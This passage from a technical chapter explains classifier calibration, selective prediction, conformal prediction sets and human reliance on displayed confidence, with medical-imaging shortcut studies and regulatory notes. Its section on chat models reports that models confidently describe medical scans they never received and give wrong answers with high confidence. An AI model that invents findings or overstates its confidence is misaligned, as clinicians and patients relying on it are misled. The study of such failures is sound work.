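When nobody can put a price on a mistake, a curve helps. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) gives the standard terms. Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those cases, usually the error rate. To draw the curve, sort labelled images by confidence, accept them from the top down, and record both figures along the way. The 1,000-image example used earlier to explain the ECE gives three points:

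| Groups accepted, by mean confidence | Coverage | Error rate of all accepted answers | Error rate of the group just added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 60% | 6.0% | 6% |
| 98% and 85% | 85% | 9.5% | 18% |
| all three | 100% | 15.6% | 50% |

The threshold should be based on the last column. The overall error rate is 9.5%, but the 250 answers added at that step are wrong 18% of the time. If preventing one mistake is worth five reviews, accepting those answers is still slightly better than reviewing them. If it is worth ten, a person should review them.

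The curve depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. A classifier that gave 99% to all its right answers and 97% to all its wrong ones would be badly overconfident on the wrong ones, yet a threshold of 98% would separate the two perfectly. A classifier that gave every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy would be calibrated, but no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Good ranking can therefore matter more than calibration when choosing which cases to refer to a person. A rule that weighs the consequences of errors against those of referral also requires accurate probabilities, at least near the threshold.

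*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) measured how far the curves of several networks fell short of a perfect ordering, in which every right answer ranks above every wrong one. Temperature scaling consistently lowered the ECE but left the shortfall largely unchanged. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes the same comparison, which used small pictures in 100 classes and three networks, none of them a large pretrained classifier: a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50. The methods that improved the curve were the ones that reordered the answers, such as averaging five separately trained networks.

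Hospital data appear to contradict this, perhaps only because of how one study measured calibration. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) examined a model that predicts 25 clinical conditions from several kinds of patient data. The worse the calibration for patients with a condition, the less the model gained from rejecting uncertain cases, and for some conditions rejecting them made its results worse. But if the researchers computed calibration error only over patients who have the condition, a high error may simply mean that the model gives these patients low probabilities. That is a ranking failure, because it places them among the patients the model confidently predicts are healthy. Either way, a user should draw the curve separately for each rare condition or defect before relying on abstention.

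### Returning several labels instead of one

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a list of labels, and the list contains the correct one at a rate the user chooses in advance. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the basic version. With an error target of 5% it runs like this:

1. Collect 999 labelled images from the place of use that played no part in training.
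2. For each one, compute a score: 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A high score means that the correct label looked unlikely.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 950th as the cut-off.
4. For a new image, compute the same score for every label, and return each label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

The position is ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of calibration images, α is the error target and the brackets mean rounding up. Here it is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950. The new image's correct label also has a score, which makes 1,000 scores in all. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, this score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950.

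Suppose the 950th score is 0.90. Then every label with a probability of at least 10% goes on the list. An image with 93.6% for "fox", 4.7% for "hyena" and 1.7% for "dog" gets a list with only "fox". An image with 55%, 37% and 8% for the same labels gets a list with "fox" and "hyena".

This argument doesn't require a calibrated classifier. If an overconfident classifier often gives the correct label a probability of only 0.1%, the cut-off rises towards 0.999 and the lists grow longer, but they still contain the correct label 95% of the time. Recalibrating first can also make the lists longer. In *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (2024), a recalibration method that gives all probabilities in a bin the same value lengthened the average list for one DINO classifier from about 3 ImageNet labels to 135, probably because it erased the order of the labels within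 each bin.

### What the 95% covers

The guarantee is an average over cases like those in the calibration set and over the calibration sets one might have drawn. With 999 calibration images, the long-run rate for any particular set will usually be within about 1.4 points of 95%.

Even if a classifier's lists of possible diagnoses contain the correct one 95% of the time overall, a radiologist can't conclude that a particular list has a 95% chance of containing it. The rate may be 99% for clear scans and 70% for blurred ones.

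The guarantee that a list of labels will include the correct one at the target rate doesn't hold within every subgroup. Lists that include the correct label for 97% of common cases and 57% of rare ones still meet a 95% target overall if rare cases make up one image in twenty. In tests on CLIP and DINO models, lists for the worst-served ImageNet class included the correct label only 36% to 56% of the time, depending on the model and method. The lowest of 1,000 classes looks bad partly by chance, since ImageNet's validation set has only about 50 photographs of each. Setting a separate cut-off for each important label or camera restores the guarantee within that group. With a 95% target, this takes at least 19 calibration images per group. With fewer, the guarantee holds only if the list contains every label.

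The coverage guarantee can also fail when conditions change. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) calibrated lists on 25,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, then applied heavy blur, snow or frost to other photographs. They found informally that the lists tended to contain the correct label about 80% of the time, against a target of 95%. The lists for hard photographs also grew from a median of 15 labels to between 41 and 63, so a sudden rise in length is a useful warning that the images have changed.

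If a system accepts lists with one label and refers the rest to a person, the guarantee doesn't cover the accepted answers on their own. Out of 1,000 images, 700 might get one label, with 49 of these wrong, and 300 might get longer lists, one of which lacks the correct label. The 50 failures would exactly meet the target, but 7% of the accepted answers would be wrong. This did not happen in Zhang and colleagues' calibration, where lists of at most one label were right 96.1% of the time. A user should measure the accuracy of the accepted answers directly.

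### Detecting unfamiliar images

A classifier of foxes, hyenas and dogs has no label for a bicycle, so its conformal prediction set can't include the correct label for a picture of one. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs are meant to flag such images before anyone reads the classifier's answer.

Low confidence is the simplest signal that a person should take over, but it reflects only the gaps between the raw scores. An image of a bicycle that scores −6 for "fox" and −9 and −10 for the other classes still gets 93.6% confidence for "fox". A detector that uses the scores themselves can flag the image because −6 is far below the usual level. Other detectors use the distance from the training images, as TrustMix does.

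The user sets the detector's alarm threshold using familiar images, for example so that it flags 5% of them. If unfamiliar images are rare, most alarms will then be false. For instance, if 20 of 10,000 images a month are unfamiliar and the detector catches 18, staff will also review about 499 familiar ones. The detector's catch rate is harder to measure than its false alarm rate, because testers can only try the kinds of unfamiliar image they have thought of.

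A detector that checks whether an image resembles the training data can miss errors caused by shortcuts, because the network learned those shortcuts from the same data. In the earlier weld example, a network that relies on the red clamp classifies a cracked weld as sound when the clamp is absent. The training collection contains 100 similar photographs, taken with the same camera in the same light, so the image's distance from the training data is small and the network's confidence may well be high. The removal test can expose the error, as can having people check a random sample of the classifier's high-confidence answers.

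### Pixel-set size as a warning sign

Kelly and colleagues propose another check. After the classifier answers, a search finds the sufficient pixel set, and the user compares its size with the sizes found for earlier right and wrong answers.

Wrong answers had larger sets than right ones by an average of 2.6% of the image area (standard error 0.4%), a difference that is statistically significant but small beside the variation between images. The 15 classifiers gave about 1,030 wrong answers and 6,470 right ones on the 500 labelled photographs, so this standard error implies that set sizes have a standard deviation of roughly 12% of the image area. If set sizes were normally distributed with that spread, a randomly chosen wrong answer would have a larger set than a randomly chosen right one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A threshold on set size that flagged 10% of the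 right answers would flag only about 14% of the wrong ones. This calculation is rough, because real set sizes are skewed and the 7,500 results are not independent, but a better one is unlikely to show that the check reliably detects wrong answers.

Some classifiers may do better than the average. The gap between right and wrong answers was 4.7 points for the "Large" ConvNeXt (7.5% versus 12.2%), 5.1 points for one of the ResNets, and only 1.3 points for the billion-parameter EVA. Kelly and colleagues say the practical implications "may be limited" and could differ between fields.

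The check also takes much more computation than confidence, which the classifier gives with every answer. ReX starts from 20 random cuts and tests 14 masked combinations for each, so it runs the classifier 280 times before it divides any region a second time. Kelly and colleagues limited their samples to 500 photographs because the experiments required so much computation. The extra computation is worthwhile only if set size provides information that confidence doesn't, which they did not test. It may not, because when a second label scores almost as high as the first, the answer tends both to have low confidence and to need more pixels to stay on top. Comparing right and wrong answers of similar confidence would show whether the wrong ones still have larger sets.

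This proposal can also miss shortcuts, because it treats a small set of pixels as a sign that the answer is right. A network that recognises cracked welds by the red clamp may need only a few of the clamp's pixels.

### What people do with a displayed confidence

Every rule so far ends with a person reviewing the case, often with the classifier's answer on the same screen. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article on how physicians use AI advice, draws on an experiment with 272 participants. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues evidently first reported this experiment in *Beyond Predictions* (2025), which has the same number of participants and shares four authors with the article.

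The participants were adults recruited online, not physicians, and the task did not involve images. They read a table of facts about a person and guessed whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote) and was right on 80% of the cases. Each participant judged 40 people, learned after each decision whether it was correct, and earned a bonus for good performance.

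| What participants saw | Mean score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Stating the overall accuracy, which the 2026 article calls the most common approach in practice, made no clear difference.

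This average combines a helpful effect with a harmful one. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that the AI had high confidence in half of its mistakes and low confidence in the other half. Seeing the confidence alongside the answer, rather than the answer alone, cut the odds that people followed a low-confidence mistake by about 40% but nearly tripled the odds that they followed a high-confidence one. Whether showing confidence helps therefore depends on how many of the classifier's mistakes have high confidence, and an overconfident classifier makes more of these.

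In the original results, showing people the AI's accuracy on similar cases raised their odds of following its confident mistakes by a factor of about 1.9. Showing its confidence raised the odds by a factor of 2.8, but the difference between the two was not significant. These results don't fully support the 2026 article's claim that accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident.

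Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied an AI's stated confidence while keeping its accuracy at 70%. Their 126 participants guessed which of three cities a photograph showed, saw the AI's suggestion and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI's average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. With calibrated confidence, people followed 28% of the wrong advice, and their accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points over their first guesses. With confidence overstated by 10 points, they followed 41% of the wrong advice and gained only 7.2 points. Understated confidence led people to reject good advice, and they gained 6.5 points. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed the overconfidence.

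Recalibrating a classifier is a better remedy than warning people that it is miscalibrated. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on every practice task. About three quarters then recognised the miscalibration, but they also lost trust in the AI's predictions and rejected more of its correct advice, so their results did not improve significantly.

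People may misjudge when to rely on an AI even when they have good information about it. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) found that showing the AI's confidence improved neither accuracy nor people's judgement of when to rely on the AI. People's misplaced confidence in themselves led to more wrong decisions about when to rely on it, even when its confidence was a good guide. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who had been told that the AI was about 76% accurate raised their own accuracy from 37.0% to only 49.8% after seeing its answers. Explanations then increased their confidence but not their accuracy. That study's test statistics imply a sample of about 27 people.

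Zhang and colleagues tested several displays on photographs, with about 150 people in each group. Each participant labelled 16 ImageNet photographs, choosing from the full 1,000 labels. The corrupted photographs gave the most instructive results:

| Display | Easy, corrupted | Hard, corrupted, shorter lists | Hard, corrupted, longer lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| Top label with confidence | 89.6% | 16.9% | 40.9% |
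| Top ten labels with confidence | 85.7% | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Conformal list | 79.5% | 45.1% | 51.1% |

On the hard photographs, people shown the top label did worse than people shown no prediction, although the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly in the middle column. The researchers had picked photographs on which the top label was almost always wrong, so the result measures how much a wrong label misleads people, not how often they would see one. The selection also partly explains why the conformal lists did well, since they contained the correct label for 90% of the chosen hard photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing no predictions for the hardest unfamiliar images.

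In Cresswell and colleagues' trial, groups of fifty people saw photographs of household objects for 0.22 seconds each and chose among 20 labels. Some groups also received lists of suggested labels from CLIP. People were more accurate with conformal lists, which averaged 1.7 labels, than with fixed lists of three or no advice, even though both kinds of list contained the correct label about equally often. But for objects that CLIP recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people with the lists tended to do worse than people without help.

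Trained inspectors may resist bad advice better than these participants, who were mostly lay people in short sessions. But suppose an inspector who would otherwise find every defect accepts the classifier's answer 41% of the time when it wrongly calls a part sound, as the participants with the overconfident AI did. The threshold for referring a part then rises from 2.0% to 3.3%, and 41% of the referred defects still leave the factory. A factory can measure this rate for its own inspectors by slipping parts with known defects into the review queue, half with the classifier's answer shown and half without. If inspectors miss more defects when they can see the answer, they should record their own judgement before seeing it.

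## Medical images

In a pneumothorax, air trapped outside the lung makes it collapse. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show patients who already have a drain. A classifier can do well on a dataset containing these X-rays by recognising the tube, but it may then miss untreated patients, who need the classifier most. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier studies of this shortcut.

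Researchers have to suspect the drain before they can test for it. Sourget and colleagues wanted a test that requires less guesswork, so they masked the organ a doctor would examine and checked whether a classifier could still detect the disease.

### Masking the organ and keeping the rest

They took 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection, and looked at five conditions. Each X-ray also got four masked versions:

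- the lungs masked along their outline
- a rectangle around the lungs masked, which can hide the heart as well
- everything outside the lungs masked
- everything outside the rectangle masked

They trained separate networks on the whole X-rays and on each masked version, then tested every network on every version. Each was a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, so the results are not direct evidence about large pretrained classifiers.

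Sourget and colleagues report the AUC, which is the chance that a network scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.93 whenever training and test images had the same kind of masking. For pneumonia, it was still 0.74 with the whole rectangle missing.

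Ordinary facts about the patient could explain some of this. What remains of the X-ray may show the patient's rough age and whether it was taken from the front or the back, which matters because staff often X-ray the sickest patients in bed, from the front. A simple statistical model given only birth year, sex and X-ray direction reached 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia. The networks did clearly better, even with the lungs hidden. The masks may also have helped, since the size of the rectangle depends on the size of the lungs.

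The networks trained on whole X-rays did better on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs, for all five conditions. This is limited evidence against them, because their training data had no images of lungs surrounded by black, and masking alone can change a classifier's output. In the earlier brain scans, for example, masking irrelevant regions changed the classification to "healthy". The networks trained on masked images don't have this problem, so their results are better evidence.

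A radiology resident with five years' experience also read 75 of the images. The images with the lungs masked out contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and he found two, one of which was an enlarged heart that the mask had left visible. The sample is small, and he didn't know the direction of the X-ray, which made even some whole images hard to judge. Still, the result suggests that the networks were using something a doctor would not recognise as a sign of disease.

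### The right place but the wrong feature

Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, taken with three kinds of camera. The task was to recognise glaucoma, which doctors diagnose from the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

| What training and test images showed | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.68 |
| Disc only, exact outline | 0.78 |
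| Disc only, rectangle | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc, exact outline | 0.58 |
| Everything except the disc, rectangle | 0.44 |

Without the disc, performance was close to guessing, as one would hope. But the network trained on discs alone was responding to the size of the disc. Its AUC rose to 1.0 when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images but not in the healthy ones. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, so doctors compare the size of the hollow in the centre of the disc with that of the whole disc.

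The enlargement was artificial, so it doesn't show how much the network depended on size in ordinary photographs. It does show that a test that only locates the part of an image a classifier uses can't establish what the classifier measures there. For example, a sufficient pixel set can lie exactly on the optic disc while the classifier measures the wrong thing. Disc size also varies between populations, so a classifier that uses it could do worse for groups that are rare in its training data.

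Testing on images from another hospital is a common way to expose shortcuts, but here the results were hard to interpret. On 22,004 X-rays from a different collection, the networks trained without the lungs or the surrounding rectangle had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.58, and those trained on the lungs alone did little better, at 0.53 to 0.60. Poor results on a new collection show that a classifier doesn't transfer, but a shortcut may not be the cause.

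Measuring calibration on images from the same collection as the training images, as Hekler and colleagues did in their biomedical tests, can't reveal a shortcut either. The shortcut works equally well on both sets, so confidence and accuracy may match until the classifier is used at a new hospital.

### Printed text and red skin in large pretrained models

Two further studies examined models related to CLIP, with much larger pretraining. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) imitated the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when few X-rays of the disease existed. They combined 2,597 older X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 X-rays of patients with and without the disease from a public GitHub collection. They used PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, to turn each X-ray into a list of numbers,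 then trained a small classifier on those lists.

The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on ill patients and on healthy ones, was 88.6% overall. It classified every NIH image correctly. On the GitHub images, its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it gave false alarms for 40% of the patients without COVID-19. These figures imply that it detected about 90% of the COVID-19 cases there. The classifier had largely learned to tell the two collections apart, and anyone who checked only the overall figure would have missed this.

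Kauffmann and colleagues then traced which parts of two X-rays made PubMedCLIP treat them as similar. In the examples they show, the similarity between COVID-19 patients came from text printed on the images. This fits the way CLIP learns, because words in a picture help match it to its caption. They inferred the link between the text and the 40% false alarms, but they tested the general weakness directly with ordinary CLIP and photographs of trucks. Adding a logo to every photograph lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%.

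Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, found a different shortcut in WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for pictures of skin lesions. They trained a simple classifier on its output to separate melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other lesions. Two of the features with the most influence on the answer "not melanoma" stood for a red or pink background. To check this, the researchers changed the amount of red in the test images:

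| | Original images | More red | After more robust training: change with more red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on melanoma | 80.5% | 59.9% | about −5 points |
| Accuracy on other lesions | 68.1% | 82.8% | – |

The share of melanomas the classifier missed doubled, from 19.5% to 40.1%. Balanced accuracy fell by only three points, from 74.3% to 71.4%, because the extra red made the classifier better at recognising harmless lesions. A hospital that monitored only balanced accuracy could easily overlook the increase in missed melanomas.

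The researchers produced the improved version by adding random variation along the "red background" feature during training, which made the feature less useful as a clue. To do this, they first had to find the feature. Suppressing red also requires care, because redness in the lesion itself can be a sign of some melanomas.

CLIP's errors also depend on how people use it. On everyday photographs, Dreyer and colleagues found that classifiers trained on CLIP's output relied more on accidental features of the training images than zero-shot labelling with written prompts did. Zero-shot labelling had more trouble with ambiguous words and with text in the picture. A hospital that trains its own final layer on a small collection of images may therefore add shortcuts that the pretrained model didn't use.

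### The same scan in a clinic and in a screening programme

A classifier can use all the right features and still become overconfident when it is moved to a population where the disease is rarer, as the factory's classifier did when its camera moved to a line with fewer defects. Suppose a classifier is calibrated at a specialist clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, and it gives 100 of the 1,000 an 80% chance of illness. Of those 100 patients, 80 are ill and 20 are healthy. The classifier therefore gives this score to the scans of 40% of all ill patients (80 of 200) and 2.5% of all healthy patients (20 of 800).

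The same classifier is then used in a screening programme where 2% of people are ill. Of 1,000 people, 20 are ill and 980 are healthy. If the images of ill and healthy people look the same as before, the classifier gives an 80% probability of illness to 40% of the ill (8 people) and 2.5% of the healthy (24.5 on average). Only about 25% of the people given that probability (8 in 32.5) are ill.

The general rule is easiest with odds, which are the probability of illness divided by the probability of health:

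new odds = stated odds × (odds of illness in the new place / odds of illness in the old place)

An 80% probability is odds of 4. The odds of illness are 0.25 at the clinic and about 0.0204 in screening, so the new odds are 0.33, which is again a probability of about 25%. The correction is large at every level:

| Stated chance of illness | Real chance where 20% are ill | Real chance where 2% are ill |
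|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 24.6% |
| 95% | 95% | 60.8% |
| 99% | 99% | 89.0% |

In the screening programme, the classifier has to state 98% before the real chance reaches 80%.

Using a classifier in the clinic after calibrating it in screening is more dangerous than the reverse. If it gives a patient a 5% chance of illness, the real chance is 39%. Staff who accept its "healthy" answers at 95% confidence would send many ill people home.

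Temperature scaling can't correct this, because it never changes which label ranks first, and lowering the probability of "ill" from 80% to 25% would. A hospital can instead subtract a constant from the raw score for "ill", here the natural logarithm of 12.25, or about 2.5. It can calculate the constant from the two prevalences alone, before anyone has labelled any new images.

The weak point is the assumption that illness looks the same in both places. Screening tends to find disease earlier, when there is less to see. If only 20% of ill people in screening had scans as suspicious as these, instead of 40%, the real chance of illness would be 14%. Both the adjusted classifier and conformal lists still need to be checked on labelled images from the new place.

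### Mammograms with three zones

*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of breast screening presented at the Radiological Society of North America's conference at the end of 2026. According to Hall, standard software gives each mammogram a cancer score but doesn't show the radiologist how reliable the score is. Kim, Bahl and colleagues added that information by sorting the software's predictions into three zones: reliable positives, reliable negatives, and uncertain cases in which the radiologist should rely on their own judgement. The aim is to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking.

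| | Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | Negative predictive value (share of negative readings that are right) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| With standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| With the three zones | 95% | 94.6% |

Hall's summary gives the sensitivity in the last row as 93%. The three conditions did not differ significantly in specificity, which is the share of healthy women with a negative reading.

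The figures in the second column can't come from an ordinary screening programme. Radiologists alone missed 38.3% of the cancers, and a third of their negative readings were wrong. For any specificity between 50% and 100%, those two figures imply that roughly 40% to 57% of the mammograms showed cancer. If 5 in 1,000 women had cancer and the specificity were 80%, the negative predictive value would be 99.8% for radiologists alone and 99.97% with the three zones, a gap of about 0.2 points instead of 28.

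The gain in sensitivity would be valuable if it held in ordinary screening. Among 10,000 women with 50 cancers, radiologists alone would miss about 19 at their study sensitivity of 61.7%, and radiologists with the three zones would miss two to four. But people read differently when half the cases are cancers, and the 61.7% suggests that the cases were hard. A difference in specificity that is not significant in a study may still matter when thousands of healthy women get extra tests. Bahl called for larger reader studies and tests in varied screening populations.

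### Abstaining on one finding at a time

A chest X-ray can show several conditions at once, and a classifier may have high confidence on one and low confidence on another. Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, summarises a study in *Scientific Reports* in which a DenseNet-121 could abstain on one condition and still classify the others. It abstained whenever the entropy of its yes-or-no prediction was above a threshold. With two possible answers, entropy always falls as the probability of the more likely one rises, so the rule is equivalent to a threshold on confidence.

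At this threshold, the network gave an answer 70% of the time. On ChestX-ray14, one of three collections in the study, balanced accuracy for the four conditions rose by 7 to 9 points, and balanced error fell by 25% to 36%. The gains persisted when the researchers trained the network on one collection and tested it on another.

If the smaller gain in points corresponds to the smaller percentage, the balanced error fell from about 25–28% to about 16–21%. That is a useful reduction, but it would still be far from safe to use the accepted answers without review.

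The saving in work may also be smaller than 70% suggests. With four conditions, if the abstentions were independent, only 24% of X-rays would get an answer on all four (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If the abstentions fell on the same X-rays, the figure could be as high as 70%. A radiologist has to open any X-ray without all four answers, and someone who opens an X-ray to look for fluid will normally read the whole image. A hospital should therefore count the X-rays answered on all four conditions before it estimates any saving.

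Entropy treats a missed diagnosis and a false alarm as equally bad. A patient with a 10% chance of a collapsed lung has an entropy of 0.33 and one with an 80% chance has 0.50, so the rule refers the second patient first. But the network classifies the first patient as negative, and if that is wrong, nobody treats the lung. The cost-based threshold from the factory example fits this case better.

Abstention would also miss confident answers based on the kind of shortcut Sourget and colleagues found in PadChest, another of the three collections.

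### Chat models that read scans

Chat models such as ChatGPT also accept medical images, but they answer in words instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. Any confidence figure they give is usually part of that text and doesn't come from a softmax over diagnoses, so the temperature scaling described earlier doesn't apply to it. Evidence about chat models is therefore of little use for judging the calibration of an image classifier.

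RadLE ("Radiology's Last Exam") tests chat models on cases chosen to be difficult, so its results don't describe accuracy on everyday X-rays. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported that Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro was 51% accurate on the first version, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists.

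The second version has 200 cases and also scores confidence, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Each of 16 models had to rate its confidence from 0 to 4 or answer "I don't know". A right answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists got 988.7 of 2,000 possible points. The highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, got 758, although Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy.

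With ten points at stake on each of 200 cases, a model that is always fully confident and right on 60% of them scores 1,200 − 800 = 400. A model that declines 90 cases and is right on 100 of the other 110 scores 1,000 − 100 = 900, although it names fewer correct diagnoses. The Decoder reports that several models would have scored much better by declining more cases. Open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) and models trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

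The scoring rewards abstention more than it rewards calibration. If c points are at stake and the chance of being right is p, the expected score is

c × p − c × (1 − p) = c × (2p − 1)

This is positive whenever p is above 50%, and it grows with c. If lower confidence levels win and lose proportionally fewer points, a model whose probability of being right is 55% scores best by reporting the highest confidence, so this rule, unlike the Brier score, is not proper. A high score shows that a model can distinguish when it is more likely right than wrong, which is valuable, but it doesn't show that the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

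### Answers about images that nobody supplied

In March 2026, researchers reported that chat models often describe medical images they have not received. In the experiment, described in Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate*, the researchers asked 12 models questions such as which tissue a microscope slide showed, sometimes with the image and sometimes without it. Without the image, the models occasionally pointed out that it was missing, but they usually described one anyway and answered the question. This happened in all 20 subject areas, but especially in medicine, where the invented findings leaned towards conditions that need urgent care.

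*MIRAGE* (2026), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, reports that for every model and every test, accuracy without images was greater than the extra accuracy from adding them. This is less striking than it sounds because accuracy without images includes correct guesses. On questions with four options, guessing gives 25%. If a model scores 40% without images and 75% with them, the images add 35 percentage points, which is less than 40 but is still most of the model's 50-point advantage over guessing.

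The preprint also reports that a small language model, trained only on questions and answers with the images removed, beat all the leading chat models and human radiologists on a test of chest X-rays. The wording of the questions must have given away many of the answers, so a high score on that test is poor evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

An image classifier also gives an answer for any input, even though it has no question text to guess from. The input could be a black rectangle from a failed file transfer. The blank-image test described earlier shows which answer the classifier would give in that case, and software that rejects empty or damaged files costs very little.

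### What regulators ask

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices. The law exempts programs that help clinicians make decisions if they meet four conditions. The first, according to Mondaq's legal briefing *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, is that the program must not be intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image. A classifier that detects pneumonia on X-rays therefore can't use the exemption, even if it is well calibrated and a doctor carefully checks its answers.

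The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026, and lawyers disagree about one change. The earlier guidance discussed automation bias and urgent decisions under the third condition, and the revision removed that discussion. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) treats the removal as a retreat from both concerns. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) points out that urgency now counts under the fourth condition, because clinicians in a hurry are more likely to accept a machine's answer without checking it. The second reading is more complete because it accounts for the urgency test's move. The dispute changes little for image classifiers, which already fail the first condition.

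The revision didn't expressly change how the FDA treats AI, according to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products*. For decision-support software, the agency still focuses on whether a clinician can understand the basis of a recommendation, and a confidence score alone does not provide that basis. FDA guidance isn't legally binding, and the agency can change it at any time.

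More changes are likely. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper inviting comments on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images, including how to evaluate these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the proposed approach as based on competency. In October, the FDA made AI one of its priorities for guidance in the 2027 financial year, according to Taylor's (2026) *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

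The European Union's AI Act (2024), as adopted, classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. Article 15 requires such systems to be appropriately accurate, and manufacturers must state in the instructions the system's accuracy and the metric they used. These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The article doesn't mention calibration, so a manufacturer could state 94% accuracy for a classifier whose average confidence is 99%. A hospital that wants to act on the classifier's confidence should ask for the calibration results and the prevalence of the condition in the test set.

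### From laboratory findings to harm

The evidence of shortcuts comes from archived images, so no patient's treatment depended on the classifiers' answers. Sourget and colleagues masked old X-rays, Kauffmann and colleagues simulated a past pandemic, and Dreyer and colleagues recoloured photographs. A shortcut can injure a patient only if a hospital uses the classifier, the classifier errs on that patient, a clinician accepts the error, and the error changes the treatment. A laboratory study can show that the classifier is likely to err, but it doesn't measure the other steps.

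The Decoder describes a 2025 Polish study in which doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something else may have changed over the same period, and a missed growth doesn't always become a cancer. It concerns doctors' skill, not a classifier's confidence, but it suggests that handing uncertain cases back to a person works less well if that person has lost practice.

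A lack of documented harm would be weak evidence of safety, because a single hospital would probably not notice a moderate increase in errors. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 women a year, 50 of them have cancer, and radiologists normally miss five. If an overconfident classifier raised the expected number of misses to eight, the hospital would have little reason to suspect it, because radiologists alone would miss eight or more in about 12% of years. Many of the missed cancers would also be found only months or years later.

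Ten such hospitals together would normally expect 50 misses, and 80 would be very hard to attribute to chance. To find out whether misplaced confidence caused the excess, the hospitals would need to have stored the classifier's confidence for every image and the radiologist's own reading from before the classifier's answer appeared.

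## Road vehicles and aircraft

A self-driving car uses image classification to read signs and traffic lights and to identify objects on the road. Identifying an object helps the car predict its movement, since a cyclist will move differently from a parked van. Cars with a human driver use sign reading for speed-limit warnings. In aviation, possible uses include guiding landings and detecting other aircraft.

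Large pretrained classifiers are hard to run on the hardware in low-cost sign readers. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) tested LENS-Net, a sign reader based on CLIP, on a small computer more powerful than the chips they describe as typical of production sign readers. LENS-Net was too demanding for the computer's graphics processor, so they ran it on the main processor, where it processed 0.44 frames a second. At that rate, a car at 71 km/h travels about 45 metres between frames, and a sign may be in view for only 40 to 60 metres. A self-driving car with a larger computer could run such a model faster, so this limit applies mainly to low-cost systems.

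### Sky pixels in photographs of traffic lights

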